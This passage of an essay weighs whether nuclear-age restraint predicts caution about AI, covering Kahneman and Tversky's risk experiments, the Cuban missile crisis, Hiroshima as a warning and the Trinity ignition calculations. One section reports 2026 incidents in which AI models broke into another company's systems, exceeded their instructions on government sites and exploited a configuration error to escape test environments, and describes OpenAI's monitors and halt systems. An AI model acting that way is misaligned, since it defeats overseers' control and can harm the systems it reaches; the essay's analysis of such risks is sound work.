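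Shah's logic is sound, since ten times a tiny risk may still be tiny. But his 10 percent estimate is less reassuring because it is five times Aaronson's limit, although he expected the efforts of people worried about extinction to reduce the risk. Shah also thought that people are generally too cautious when extinction is not at stake. If so, developers may bring some useful excess caution to their work, but the evidence for that comes from ordinary risks, not from the refusal to start a nuclear war.

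### The certainty effect

The two-button formula assumes that people weigh outcomes in proportion to their probability. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people often do not. They offered people a hypothetical choice between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain, about a month's income for a family, and an 80 percent chance of 4,000. Eighty percent took the certain sum. Kahneman and Tversky then divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25 percent chance of 3,000 or a 20 percent chance of 4,000, and 65 percent preferred the larger prize. They called the extra weight people give to sure outcomes the certainty effect.

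The effect leads people to gamble when the alternative is a certain loss. When people were asked to choose between losing 3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000, 92 percent chose the gamble, although it was worse on average. People therefore seem to find a certain loss especially hard to accept. This makes the refusal to start a nuclear war even weaker evidence about AI, because some of the aversion may disappear when the catastrophe is possible rather than certain.

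People may respond differently when the probability of a loss is very small. When the choice was between losing 5 pounds for certain and a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 5,000, 83 percent preferred the certain loss, much as people do when they buy insurance. A developer who learns that a system has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe might likewise give that chance more weight than its probability justifies. But in 2004 Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found that this depends on how people learn the odds. Those who had to discover the odds by trying the options chose as if rare outcomes mattered less than they did, partly because many had never encountered one. Developers who have released many systems without a catastrophe are more like these people than like people who are told the odds.

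These experiments use small sums and often hypothetical choices, so they are weak evidence about how a president or chief executive would treat millions of lives. But they show that people's attitudes to a certain loss and a probable one can differ by more than the difference in expected loss explains.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Defenders of the comparison can object that nuclear leaders also faced choices that carried a small chance of catastrophe. The leaders rarely considered starting an all-out war on purpose, but in several crises they took steps that might have led to one.

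In "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance," a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), the economist Schelling (1980) explained why such gambles could make sense. A threat to start a war that would destroy both sides is hard to believe, but a leader can credibly do something that makes war more likely, such as sending warships to stop another country's ships or putting bombers on alert. Once forces are close together, a nervous officer or a misunderstood order might start a war that neither government wants. The side less willing to keep running that risk gives way. Schelling compared the brink of war to a slope that gets steeper, on which anyone may slip, rather than a cliff edge where a person can stand safely and decide whether to jump.

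In the two-button example, nobody would believe a threat to cause a certain loss of 9*G* in order to gain *G*. A step that carries a 5 percent risk of that loss means an average loss of only 0.45*G*, so the other side has reason to take it seriously.

Kennedy's advisers disagreed about how safe a nuclear stalemate was. When General Leon Johnson presented the subcommittee's findings in September 1963, he said that nuclear war was impossible if rational men controlled governments. But Rusk, as quoted by the National Security Archive, argued that if both sides believed neither would use nuclear weapons, one would be tempted to push the other too far. The near certainty of catastrophe in an all-out war may have made smaller gambles look safer than they were.

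### Kennedy's odds

The most famous of these gambles began in October 1962, when American planes photographed Soviet missiles in Cuba. Kennedy responded with a naval quarantine, stopping Soviet ships from delivering more weapons. Bernstein thinks secret diplomacy would have been a safer first step. Charles Bohlen, a former ambassador to Moscow, recommended it on October 18 because the United States could still turn to other measures if it failed. None of the advisers on Kennedy's crisis committee pushed hard for it, and they generally assumed they could manage a confrontation without serious mistakes.

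Kennedy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and McGeorge Bundy all agreed that the missiles did not realistically increase the military threat to the United States. But Kennedy had publicly said that he would not allow them, and he told his advisers that if he then did nothing, "I think our risks increase." He did not see inaction as safe, and it also meant accepting a sure political loss. Kahneman and Tversky found that people are most willing to gamble when the alternative is a sure loss.

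According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said he had thought the odds of the Soviets going to war were "between one out of three and even" (quoted in Welch and Blight, *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, 1987). The Harvard Gazette (2007) attributes the same odds to historians and adds an estimate of 100 million deaths. But the remark, as Sorensen reported it, was about war with the Soviet Union, which need not have become nuclear.

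The two-button formula is a reason to doubt that Kennedy thought he faced these odds when he chose the quarantine. Accepting a one-in-three chance of war makes sense only if war is at most twice as bad as success is good. At even odds, war must be no worse than success is good. Kennedy can hardly have thought that removing the missiles was even half as good as a war that killed 100 million people would be bad. Perhaps he was thinking of a smaller war, or thought that doing nothing would also lead to war. The odds may also have seemed higher afterwards, since Sorensen credits Kennedy's skill for the peaceful outcome, and that skill is more impressive if the danger was greater.

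Kennedy's secret recordings of the meetings suggest a lower risk. Welch and Blight conclude from the transcript for October 27 that the odds of the Americans going to war were "next to zero." Kennedy kept returning to the idea of trading American missiles in Turkey for the Soviet ones in Cuba. He had Rusk prepare a statement in which the head of the United Nations would propose the trade, and apparently only three people knew about it. He also postponed any response to the loss of the U-2 over Cuba.

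The transcript contains only one discussion of how the fighting might grow into a major war with the Soviet Union. Welch and Blight take this as a sign that Kennedy and his main advisers were confident of avoiding such a war. Bernstein thinks their confidence in managing the crisis was unrealistic, and the near misses that day with the submarine B-59 and the nuclear-armed American fighters support his view. Welch and Blight accept that an accidental clash might have left Kennedy no choice but to fight. So even if he was almost certain not to attack on purpose, the risk that Schelling described could have been much larger.

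### What the gambles say about restraint

The crises bring the nuclear record closer to the AI case, because they show what leaders did when catastrophe was possible but not certain. However, they are poor evidence that people refuse such risks. Kennedy apparently believed that his course might lead to war, yet he chose it over a safer one for a largely political gain. The catastrophe did not happen, but that is also the most likely result of accepting a 5 percent risk.

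Kennedy's conduct still gives some encouragement to those who expect AI developers to be careful. He was willing to take a risk, but he chose the quarantine over the stronger military action that the Joint Chiefs wanted, and he tried to reduce the danger as it grew. On October 27 his brother privately assured the Soviet ambassador that the missiles in Turkey would be removed, a concession that could have hurt Kennedy badly if it had become public.

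AI developers might do the same if they could see the risk rising. On October 27 the signs were clear, since Kennedy had just lost a plane and Soviet ships were again moving towards the quarantine line. But a successful AI release looks much the same whether the chance of catastrophe was zero or 5 percent. Even in 1962, leaders could see only part of the danger. McNamara concluded that such crises cannot be managed and must be avoided, but only after revelations decades later showed him how many things had nearly gone wrong.

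## How easily the harm can be imagined

When Kennedy and his advisers talked about nuclear war, they knew what an atomic bomb did to a city because the United States had destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Nobody has seen a misaligned AI system take over, and the people who fear it do not agree on what it would look like. If leaders held back from nuclear war partly because they could picture it, governments and AI developers may lack that reason for restraint.

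The forum post *AI Hiroshima (Does A Vivid Example Of Destruction Forestall Apocalypse?)* suggests that the Cold War would have been more likely to turn into open war if nobody had ever dropped an atomic bomb on a city, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed everyone what the weapons did. Its author admits that this belief rests "solely on priors" and not on research. The author also thinks politicians and the public worry that AI will take jobs, but not that it will cause devastation.

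The argument assumes that people take a danger more seriously when they can picture it, and that taking it seriously makes them hold back. Psychologists have studied how memory and imagination affect people's estimates of danger, but they can't test by experiment whether a mental picture stops a president from starting a war.

### Availability

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It goes wrong when something other than frequency makes the examples easy to recall.

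Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but words are easier to think of by their first letter. Of the 152 people, 105 chose first place for most of the letters. The median estimate for each letter was that it came first twice as often as third.

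The same bias appeared when people had to construct examples instead of remembering them, which is closer to imagining an AI takeover. Participants saw two grids of crosses, one with three rows of eight and the other with nine rows of two, and compared the number of paths from top to bottom that pass through one cross in each row. Both grids have 512 paths (8³ = 2⁹), but 46 of 54 people thought the wide grid had more. Tversky and Kahneman suggested this was partly because its paths are shorter and so easier to visualize. If scenarios work the same way, people will underrate a disaster that takes many small steps, such as an AI system slowly acquiring money and computers, compared with one that takes a single missile launch.

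Detail can also make people overestimate how probable a scenario is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how probable it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave higher estimates, although the two events together cannot be more probable than the break alone. A detailed account of an AI takeover could mislead people in the same way.

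*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) looked for such errors in judgments about real dangers. The researchers formed 106 pairs from 41 causes of death and asked 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters in Eugene, Oregon, which cause in each pair killed more Americans. Strokes killed 85 percent more people than all accidents combined, but only 20 percent of the students and 23 percent of the League members thought strokes killed more. Asthma killed about 20 times as many people as tornadoes, but most of the students thought tornadoes killed more. In a later experiment, people could not correct their errors even after the researchers described the biases and warned against them.

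Lichtenstein and colleagues attributed these errors partly to news coverage and to how easy some deaths are to remember or imagine. Pachur disputes this in *The perception of dramatic risks*, arguing that the media are biased toward dramatic deaths but people's minds are not. Another possible explanation for some of the errors is that people in the study tended to overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones, and dramatic causes such as tornadoes are often rare.

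If the bias is real, it affects how likely people think a disaster is. It therefore matters less for the refusal to launch an all-out nuclear attack, whose result was nearly certain, than for gambles like the one over Cuba and for AI, where people disagree mainly about how likely a catastrophe is.

### Dread

*Perception of Risk* (1987), by the psychologist Paul Slovic, describes another reason some dangers alarm people more than others. Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards on qualities such as how new they were, how controllable they seemed and whether they could kill many people at once. The ratings fell into two main clusters. Slovic called one "dread risk", which combined dread with a lack of control, fatal consequences and catastrophic potential. The other, "unknown risk", covered hazards that seemed new, hard to observe and slow to show their effects. Nuclear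 weapons and nuclear power scored highest on dread. The more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted it strictly regulated.

An AI takeover seems to have most of the qualities in both clusters, so people might come to dread it before anything like it has happened. They dreaded nuclear power before any reactor accident had killed large numbers of people. In one of the studies Slovic reviewed, students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked it the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, ahead of smoking and driving. But nuclear power shared its name and its radiation with the bomb, so people may have pictured a reactor accident by thinking of Hiroshima.

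Experts on risk ranked nuclear power only 20th. Their judgments followed estimates of annual deaths much more closely than the public's did, and were only weakly related to dread. AI developers are experts too, and if they judged misaligned AI by annual deaths, it would rank near the bottom. Dread may therefore do more to make voters demand regulation than to make engineers cautious.

### What people did after Hiroshima

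The best support for the argument from vividness is Wellerstein's account of Truman, who stopped the atomic bombing once he understood how many civilians it was killing. But in an August 1945 Gallup poll, 85 percent of Americans approved of the bombings. Many had seen photographs of the mushroom cloud and the flattened city, but few had seen what happened to the people. A year later *The New Yorker* gave an entire issue to John Hersey's report on six survivors, which made the suffering much easier to imagine. Even so, seven decades later most respondents in Sagan and Valentino's experiment preferred a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to an invasion.

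Knowledge of Hiroshima also did not keep arsenals small. The United States had about 300 nuclear weapons in 1950 and more than 31,000 in 1967, and the world total peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. Defenders of the argument can reply that it is about using the weapons, not owning them. A threat deters only if the enemy can imagine what would happen, so the horror of Hiroshima may even have made the weapons more worth having. The distinction between using and owning is fair for nuclear weapons, but it doesn't help with AI if just building a system is dangerous.

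Picturing an enemy with a weapon can also make people hurry to build their own. The Manhattan Project began largely because scientists who had fled Europe imagined Hitler with an atomic bomb, which the German program never came close to producing. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to build a Soviet bomb as fast as possible. In the late 1950s, Americans feared a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor and responded by building more missiles, but by the autumn of 1961 American intelligence had found only a handful of Soviet intercontinental missiles.

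Falling behind a rival is a familiar kind of harm, and probably easier for most politicians to imagine than losing control of a machine. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that President Trump agreed in September to share information about AI dangers with China's president, Xi Jinping. But Trump then told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and meant to stay there.

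### *The Day After*

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which a nuclear war destroys Kansas City and survivors in nearby Lawrence slowly die of radiation sickness. If vivid images change how people think about nuclear weapons, this broadcast should have done so.

Researchers surveyed people before and after the film. Some found that viewers worried more about nuclear war and rated their own chances of surviving one lower, but opinions on arms control and defense spending hardly changed. The film's effects were hard to study because people chose whether to watch it, and weeks of publicity had reached those who did not. It may also have told viewers little they didn't already believe.

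President Reagan saw the film at Camp David on October 10. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the United States had to do all it could to have a deterrent and to make sure there was never a nuclear war. The diary shows that the film upset him, but not that it changed his policy. He had already said in April 1982 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought," and new American missiles arrived in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

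The film may have added to Reagan's dislike of nuclear weapons, but nobody can separate its effect on the 1987 treaty that eliminated those missiles from the effect of other events. By 1987 Reagan had also sat through a Pentagon briefing on nuclear war plans, learned how badly a NATO exercise had frightened Moscow and found a negotiating partner in Mikhail Gorbachev. Popular accounts often credit the film with the treaty. In one story, Reagan sent the director, Nicholas Meyer, a telegram saying the film had played a part in his diplomacy, but Meyer has said the telegram is a myth.

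### AI in films

People can already picture an AI disaster. In *The Terminator* (1984), a military computer system starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors with robots. Most people who hear a warning about AI have probably seen something like it, which may make the warning easier to dismiss. *The Day After* was fiction too, but its viewers knew that nuclear missiles were real and that some stood in Kansas and Missouri. People who think of *The Terminator* remember time travel and a metal skeleton, and can reasonably say that neither exists. The paperclip maximizer is also easy to remember, but it sounds absurd.

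Fiction about computers has influenced policy at least once. In June 1983, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. According to the journalist Fred Kaplan, Reagan asked the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff whether anyone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. A week later, the chairman reported that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. In September 1984, Reagan signed a directive on computer security.

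The film worked as a warning because officials could check whether the danger from the hacker was real. They couldn't check the other danger in the story, a computer that keeps playing its war game when its operators want it to stop, because no such machine existed in 1983. AI companies can now test for that kind of behavior, and they sometimes find it when they aren't looking for it.

### Whether a warning event could replace Hiroshima

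*AI Hiroshima* asks whether a survivable AI disaster would make humanity more likely to survive the arrival of more powerful systems. Its examples of what might cause one are a military AI, a trading system that crashes the world's financial markets and, less seriously, a strawberry-picking robot that rips off people's noses. The author stresses that this is not a proposal to cause such a disaster, but would take one as a small sign that humanity was on a path to survival.

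That last step does not follow, even if warnings help, because a disaster would also be evidence that AI is hard to control. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control. If it is hard, there is an 80 percent chance of a warning event, and humanity's chance of survival is 50 percent with a warning and 30 percent without. If it is easy, there is a 20 percent chance of a warning event, and the chance of survival is 95 percent with a warning and 90 percent without. A warning improves the odds in both cases, but someone who does not know which case is real should lower their estimate of the chance of survival from 68.5 percent to 59 percent after learning that a warning event has occurred.

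How much a warning would help depends on what people learn from it. Hiroshima was unusually clear because everyone knew what had destroyed the city and who had used it, and nobody could call the bomb harmless afterwards. If an AI trading system crashed the markets, people might blame the bank that ran it, a bug or a hacker, and the response might just be new trading rules. A company could also patch the fault and conclude that the danger had passed, as DF suggested in the exchange with Shah. The most dangerous kind of misaligned system would give no such warning, because it would behave well until it was strong enough to take control.

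A warning event need not kill many people. Slovic pointed out that a train crash with many deaths may cause little public alarm, because people understand trains, while a small accident with an unfamiliar technology can have huge consequences if people take it as a sign of worse to come. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation and much stronger opposition to nuclear power. It also shows that the reaction to a warning can be a poor match for the danger. After an AI incident, people might adopt rules that do nothing about misalignment, or a government might mainly notice the system's potential as a weapon.

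### OpenAI's two pauses

Several incidents in 2026 led OpenAI to stop some of its own work, though nothing AI systems did that year resembled Hiroshima. The incidents give limited evidence of how a developer reacts to a warning.

In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. On August 7, OpenAI determined that an upcoming model called Astra might be capable enough at cyberattacks to cross the "critical" threshold in the company's safety rules. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, gives these as the main reasons for a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, along with many other jobs involving Astra.

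OpenAI used the time to isolate its research computers better and to monitor more of its training. Under the new rules, staff who receive a top-priority alert are supposed to pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses a substantial amount of computing power, about a fifth as much as running the monitored models. Fortune (2026) noted that a model's written reasoning, part of what the monitors examine, is not always an accurate guide to its goals. OpenAI also began rewriting its main safety document, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but said that the changes were not simply a reaction to the break-in.

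There are two accounts of what caused the September pause. Condon reported that OpenAI announced it on September 25, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. In one case, the agents found keys to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gave a different cause. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, the company said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to gain limited internet access. If those dates are right, the pause began five days before it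 was announced, so the disclosure about federal websites can't have caused it, although OpenAI may already have known of those incidents.

During the pause, OpenAI also delayed its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety*, quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar." It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same day, argued that developers should have to document their safety measures before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. By November, OpenAI was training its models without live internet access and had built a system that could stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an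 order to halt.

These pauses are some of the best evidence for the developer version of the argument. OpenAI stopped valuable work over incidents that killed nobody and left no memorable image, so some restraint is possible without a disaster like Hiroshima. The company could see that a model had reached the internet without permission, and seeing this did not require imagining an AI takeover.

But the restraint was brief, and the first repairs were not enough. A month after OpenAI announced better barriers between its models and the internet, another model got through them. This resembles the partial repair that DF had warned about, except that the monitors caught the model, perhaps because OpenAI had expanded them in August. By September 11 the company had also released GPT-6 Astra, the first model in the line that had helped cause the August pause.

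The warnings had less effect on others. Anthropic had found that its own models had broken into real systems during tests. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company nevertheless said in August that its most capable models would not require a pause if developers followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. It may have been right, but it had once promised to pause if its models reached certain capabilities, and it softened that promise in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped the whole industry would slow down, while the company described how AI was speeding up its research. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, talked to staff about a joint pause with rival companies, but *OpenAI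 seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) suggests that agreement might be difficult. On November 18 California sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which, the state said, AI agents had escaped their test environments. A court order could force OpenAI to keep its new safeguards, but it would not bind a developer in another country.

### Harm without a single picture

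AI may also cause harm too slowly for any single event to represent it. An essay from the Modern War Institute, a research center at West Point, contrasts the atomic bomb, whose effects were instant and visible to all, with technologies such as electricity, which took decades to spread. Even after American and British weather planes collected radioactive traces of the first Soviet atomic test on paper filters, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe the result. The essay expects no comparable way to detect superintelligence, which people may recognize only gradually.

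The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists essay that compared AI to nuclear winter describes slow damage as already under way, such as disinformation that spreads distrust and social media algorithms that deepen political divisions. These are poor examples of misaligned AI seizing power, since people produce much of the disinformation on purpose. But people could also lose control to AI gradually, with no ruined city to photograph, if companies and governments handed more and more decisions to AI systems and found it harder each year to take them back.

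People are also bad at extending a rapidly growing series from its first few steps. Tversky and Kahneman gave students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8. The median answer was 512. Another group saw the same numbers in descending order, so that the first few products were larger, and gave a median answer of 2,250. The correct answer is 40,320. People who judge harm from AI by its modest beginnings will badly underestimate it if it compounds in this way, but will be about right if it grows slowly or levels off.

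People can come to picture a slow harm, however. Nobody had seen a nuclear winter, but in October 1983, three weeks before *The Day After* aired, the astronomer Carl Sagan described one in *Parade*, a magazine that came with millions of Sunday newspapers. Scientists kept arguing about how cold it would get, but they agreed on a mechanism simple enough to draw, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. AI researchers have not agreed on a comparably simple mechanism by which misaligned AI would cause harm.

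## Estimating rare disasters from nuclear weapons and from AI

In 1942 a few American physicists worried that the atomic bomb they hoped to build might set fire to the atmosphere and kill everyone. Going ahead with the first test is the decision in nuclear history most similar to releasing a powerful AI system. Nobody wanted the harm or had seen anything like it, and it would have killed the people who caused it. The physicists had to work out whether a catastrophe was possible at all, whereas a president considering an all-out nuclear strike can be nearly certain of one.

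### Igniting the atmosphere

Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* presents a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe about whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Bethe headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb. Edward Teller had suggested that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to be head of Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to run such a risk. Bethe meanwhile calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely."

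Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in report LA-602, dated August 1946. This was a year after the first test, but Konopinski had done similar work before the test. The reaction can spread only if the air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. Most of the loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when they swerve past nuclei. This radiation escapes because air is transparent to it. The report calls the ratio of the rate of loss to the rate of gain the safety factor.

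Where the physics was uncertain, the three physicists chose assumptions that overstated the danger. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei fused whenever they collided hard enough, and that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they thought a common reaction could yield. (Later measurements suggest nitrogen fuses at most half as readily as they assumed.) Even under these assumptions, the air would have lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The safety factor, the ratio of losses to gains, was lowest at roughly 100 billion degrees, where it was about 1.6. Heating enough air to that temperature would have taken a bomb with a volume of more than 1,000 cubic meters, whereas the plutonium in the first bomb was about the size of a softball. In such a large mass of hot air, electrons would also lose energy to light, which would stop the reaction.

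The report still ends by calling further work "highly desirable," because the argument is complex and good experimental data are lacking. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore laboratory, showed that no bomb could ignite the air or the oceans. They calculated that igniting the oceans would take an explosion of 20 million megatons, even if the water contained about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it does.

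### Compton's threshold and Hamming's arithmetic

In a popular version of the story, Compton set a limit on the acceptable risk. This version comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, and modern accounts disagree about the number. Horgan reports that Compton approved the test after calculating odds slightly below one in three million. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives a limit of three in a million, nine times as high.

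There may have been no such limit. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and wrote: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus questions how much of Buck's interview took place, since many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. The figure is therefore poor evidence that the bomb's builders chose an acceptable chance of extinction, although people often cite it as a precedent for AI.

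Richard Hamming, a mathematician at Los Alamos, remembered the calculation differently from Bethe. Shortly before the test, a man asked him to check some arithmetic, which he said gave the probability that the bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming found the arithmetic apparently correct, but he could not vouch for the formulas describing how oxygen and nitrogen nuclei capture particles, because nobody could have done experiments at the energies involved. The man replied that he wanted only the arithmetic checked, not the physics. When Hamming told a friend how much this troubled him, the friend answered that "no one will ever blame you."

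The episode is some of the best support for the developer version of the argument, because the physicists noticed a remote danger and put capable people to work on it in the middle of a war. Ord (2022), a philosopher who studies catastrophic risks, credits them for this in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*. But he criticizes the conditions in which they worked, because wartime secrecy ruled out external review and the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe, since their country wanted it. He suggests that the project could have asked one team to make the best possible case for stopping and another to analyze the problem independently.

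### Castle Bravo

Ord doubts that the physicists managed the risk well enough, and his main evidence is an error that Los Alamos made later. On March 1, 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives it as 4 to 8. The bomb released 15 megatons, about two and a half times a middle estimate of 6.

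The designers had overlooked a reaction in the bomb's fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, only 40 percent of the lithium was lithium-6, the form they expected to contribute to the explosion. They expected the rest, lithium-7, to do almost nothing. But fast neutrons from the explosion split lithium-7 too, producing tritium, a fusion fuel. Ord says the lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6.

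Fallout from the Castle Bravo test spread over 7,000 square miles. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013), in *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore*, count about 665 islanders who received too much radiation. The fallout also reached a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

Ord thinks humanity should have demanded less than a 1 percent chance of a major error in the ignition calculation. Yet Los Alamos made a major error in a somewhat similar calculation, for the Castle Bravo test, twelve years after Teller warned of ignition, when it had more knowledge and had spent longer on the problem. This is a fair reason for doubt, but the two calculations had different aims. Castle Bravo's designers wanted an accurate prediction, so an error in either direction mattered, while those who studied ignition wanted an upper limit and deliberately overstated the danger. An overlooked reaction that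 raised energy production two and a half times would have eliminated the safety factor of 1.6, but only at temperatures that no bomb could produce in enough air.

### When a reassuring argument may be wrong

Ord and his co-authors show how to allow for mistakes of this kind. If a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, that figure assumes that the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument, and let ¬A mean that the argument is flawed. The total probability is then

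P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | ¬A) × P(¬A)

In words, it is the risk if the argument is sound, weighted by the chance that it is sound, plus the risk if the argument is flawed, weighted by the chance that it is flawed. In their example, there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second part of the sum is therefore one in a million, whatever the report says:

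| Risk according to the report | Total risk |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | Just over 1 in a million |

The possibility of error adds little to a large stated risk but accounts for nearly all of the total when the stated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. With the same assumptions about error, that figure would also rise to one in a million.

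Flawed arguments are fairly common. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 percent of medical papers would face retraction if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also discuss a safety analysis that put the risk of a particle collider at Brookhaven destroying the Earth at less than two in a billion a year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, over a million times the stated risk.

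That analysis did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety without allowing for the observation selection effect. The collider had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out. Their corrected figure was below one in a trillion, so the collider was safe even though the safety argument was flawed. The risk estimate therefore depends heavily on P(X | ¬A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is usually the hardest number to estimate.

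In the ignition case, Bethe's "simply impossible" means that P(X | A) is zero, but the total risk could still be above zero. If both of the 1-in-1,000 figures applied to his argument, the total would be one in a million. That would satisfy the limit of three in a million in one version of Compton's story but break the limit of one in three million in the other, so the two versions would lead to different decisions. Someone who thought the conclusion would almost certainly be right even if the argument were flawed could reasonably be much less worried.

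One might object that errors can also make a risk look larger than it is. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that if the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any correction will raise it. Another objection is that, by this reasoning, nobody could safely drop a pencil. They reply that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil to the end of the world, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause it.

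For AI, the formula is mainly useful for checking very low risk estimates. Suppose a company concludes that its new system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 10 percent chance that its argument is flawed, and a 2 percent chance of catastrophe in that case, the total risk is about 0.2 percent, or twenty times the company's figure. Over many releases, that risk would accumulate to a level that is far too high. But if someone estimates the risk at 30 percent, accounting for possible error could easily lower the total.

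### What AI developers cannot calculate

The physicists of the 1940s understood the forces between nuclei well enough to reduce the danger to a comparison between energy gained and energy lost. Hamming worried that a few quantities in this established theory had not been measured. For misaligned AI, nobody has an established theory in which to use such measurements. Developers can predict fairly well how a language model's average error in predicting text will fall as they make it larger, but no equation turns a description of the training into a probability that the system will pursue a goal nobody intended.

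Airlines and insurers can estimate risks without such theories because they have records of thousands of crashes and fires. There is much less data on nuclear war, but estimates can still draw on the decades since 1949 and the near misses. No comparable record exists for an AI takeover. A year without a takeover is weak evidence of safety if no AI system that year was capable of one.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the difference is only one of degree. It compares warnings about AI to those of the engineers who tried to stop the 1986 launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either, but someone had to decide whether to launch, and rough expert judgment was the best evidence available. The same is true when a company decides whether to release an AI system.

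The shuttle also shows that rough judgments can be good. Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The engineers, who had seen damage to the rocket seals before the accident, were nearly right, but it took all 135 flights to show this. Nobody will be able to check estimates of the chance of human extinction this way.

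Like Häggström, *Big Bang, Low Bar* treats the puzzles about tiny probabilities as irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are much larger. This makes it more important to know whose estimates to trust.

### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. For several months, 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) estimated the chances of disasters by 2100 and tried to persuade each other. The expert figures below come from AI specialists for the AI questions and nuclear weapons specialists for the nuclear ones.

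| Disaster by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median specialist |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills at least 10% of humanity | 2.1% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10% of humanity | 4% | 8% |
| Nuclear weapons cause human extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |

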